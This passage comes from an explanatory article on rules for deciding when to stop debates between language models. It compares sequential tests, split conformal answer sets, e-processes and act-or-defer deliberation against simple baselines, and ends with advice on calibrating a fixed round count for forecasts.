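| Exam questions | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| Exam questions | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. On maths, the test nearly always stopped the debate after one round, which consists of four calls, three for answers and one for the judge's score. The models had therefore usually not read one another's answers. On the exam questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round cap.

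The cause was the judge's scores, which averaged 0.93 in debates that ended with the right answer and 0.95 in debates that ended with a wrong one. The models converged either way, so the test could not use the scores to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This was already apparent from the 40 calibration questions, and Morandi regards such early warnings as the method's main benefit.

The maths curves may also be unreliable. At 99% accuracy, fewer than one debate in 40 would be expected to end in a wrong answer, so the curve for wrong answers is probably based on very few cases.

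### A calibrated answer set

*From Debate to Decision* describes a rule that stops when only one answer remains plausible, using past questions to define "plausible". Three models each state a probability for every option, and the program averages them. For each calibration question, whose answer is known, it calculates

1 − (average probability of the correct option).

With 99 calibration questions and a 95% target, the cut-off q is the 95th smallest of these values. For a new question, the answer set contains every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.95, for example, any option with an average probability of 0.05 or more is included.

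This technique is called *split conformal prediction*. If the new questions and the calibration questions are effectively random samples from the same pool, the set contains the correct option at least 95% of the time on average, even if the models' own probabilities are badly calibrated. The experiments used a separate cut-off for each round, and the sets contained the correct option for 93.0% to 97.6% of questions, depending on the subject and round.

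When the set contains a single option, the program gives that answer. When it contains several or none, a person decides. In physics, the program had settled 47.8% of questions after the first answers and 87.2% after three exchanges. In law, it settled only 6.2%, and the average set still contained about seven of the ten options.

In law, the answers the program settled before the last round were right 90.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for answers settled by unanimity. But unanimity settled 87.7% of the law questions by the end. The answer set improves accuracy because hard questions go to people, not because the models reason better.

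Of the 586 debates that ended in a unanimous wrong answer, 81.9% had more than one option in the final set, so a person would have seen them, as did 31.9% of the debates that ended in a unanimous right answer. A much simpler rule, flagging any debate where the top answer's average probability was below 0.95, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

The 95% guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, but not to the first round in which the set contains a single option. Stopping there favours rounds in which the set happens to be small, including those where it has just lost the correct option. With four rounds and a 5% risk in each, the correct option could be missing at least once on up to 20% of questions. Raising the target to 98.75% in every round would restore the guarantee, but the sets would be larger and the program would settle fewer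 questions.

Answers that settled late were also less reliable. On a large set of logic questions, 91.0% of answers that settled immediately were right, compared with about 81% of those that settled in the last two rounds. *Consilience* (2026) uses conformal calibration to decide when to end a discussion between models with different private facts and take a vote. Its guarantee also applies to each round separately.

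An answer set is less useful for a yes-or-no forecast. If the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15, both answers stay in it throughout the invented tram exchange, and a person has to decide. The set also doesn't provide a better probability than the 0.46 the reviser ended with.

### What a rule needs to track accuracy

Better statistics alone can't make a stopping rule track accuracy. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that remains valid no matter when one stops. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes it as the wealth of a gambler who keeps betting against a hypothesis.

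*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a program has sampled enough answers from a model. The test certifies that one answer dominates the model's responses, so it quickly certifies a wrong answer when the model is confidently mistaken. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes constructing e-processes for debates as an open problem. A test of whether a consensus is correct would need a model of how groups vote when they are right and when they are wrong.

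A program can use past debates with known answers to decide when to stop a new one. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) summarise each round of a debate by the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next one. The program finds the past debates that looked most similar at the same round and calculates what share of them had the right answer at that point. It then subtracts one allowance for chance and another for differences between the debates. If the result is above a threshold, the program gives the leading answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and a question still unresolved after four rounds goes to a person.

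The program answered 71.1% of exam questions and got 93.9% of those right. A plain threshold on the probability of the leading answer, tuned to answer equally often, got 93.8% right, so the program's more elaborate stopping rule was essentially no more accurate. Its advantage is that the user can set an acceptable rate of wrong answers in advance, and the program works out when to stop.

The experiments were an easy test of that promise, because on all six benchmarks the permitted rate of wrong answers was higher than the debate's own error rate. For the exam questions, the limit was 38% and the models were wrong 16% of the time after the last round, so answering every question at that point would have met it.

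A strict limit needs a lot of labelled data. The largest group of similar debates had 512, and its allowance for chance was about 0.08, so the program could have certified an accuracy of only about 92% even if all 512 had been right. On a benchmark with 756 questions, half of them for testing, it answered only 9%.

None of these studies tested a stopping rule on forecasts of future events. A simpler approach for such forecasts is to choose a fixed number of rounds using questions that have since resolved. An experimenter could run the exchange on those questions for the maximum number of rounds, then calculate the average Brier score for the single-shot predictions and for the predictions after each round. The round with the best score would become the fixed limit. If the single-shot predictions scored best, there would be no reason to run the exchange.

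The outcomes must be more recent than the models' training data, or the models may have memorized them. The sample must also be large. If another round improves the Brier score by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, it takes about 400 questions for the improvement to be twice its standard error. A new challenger or a different kind of question would require recalibration. An adaptive rule is worth adding only if it beats the best fixed number of rounds on questions that were not used to choose either.
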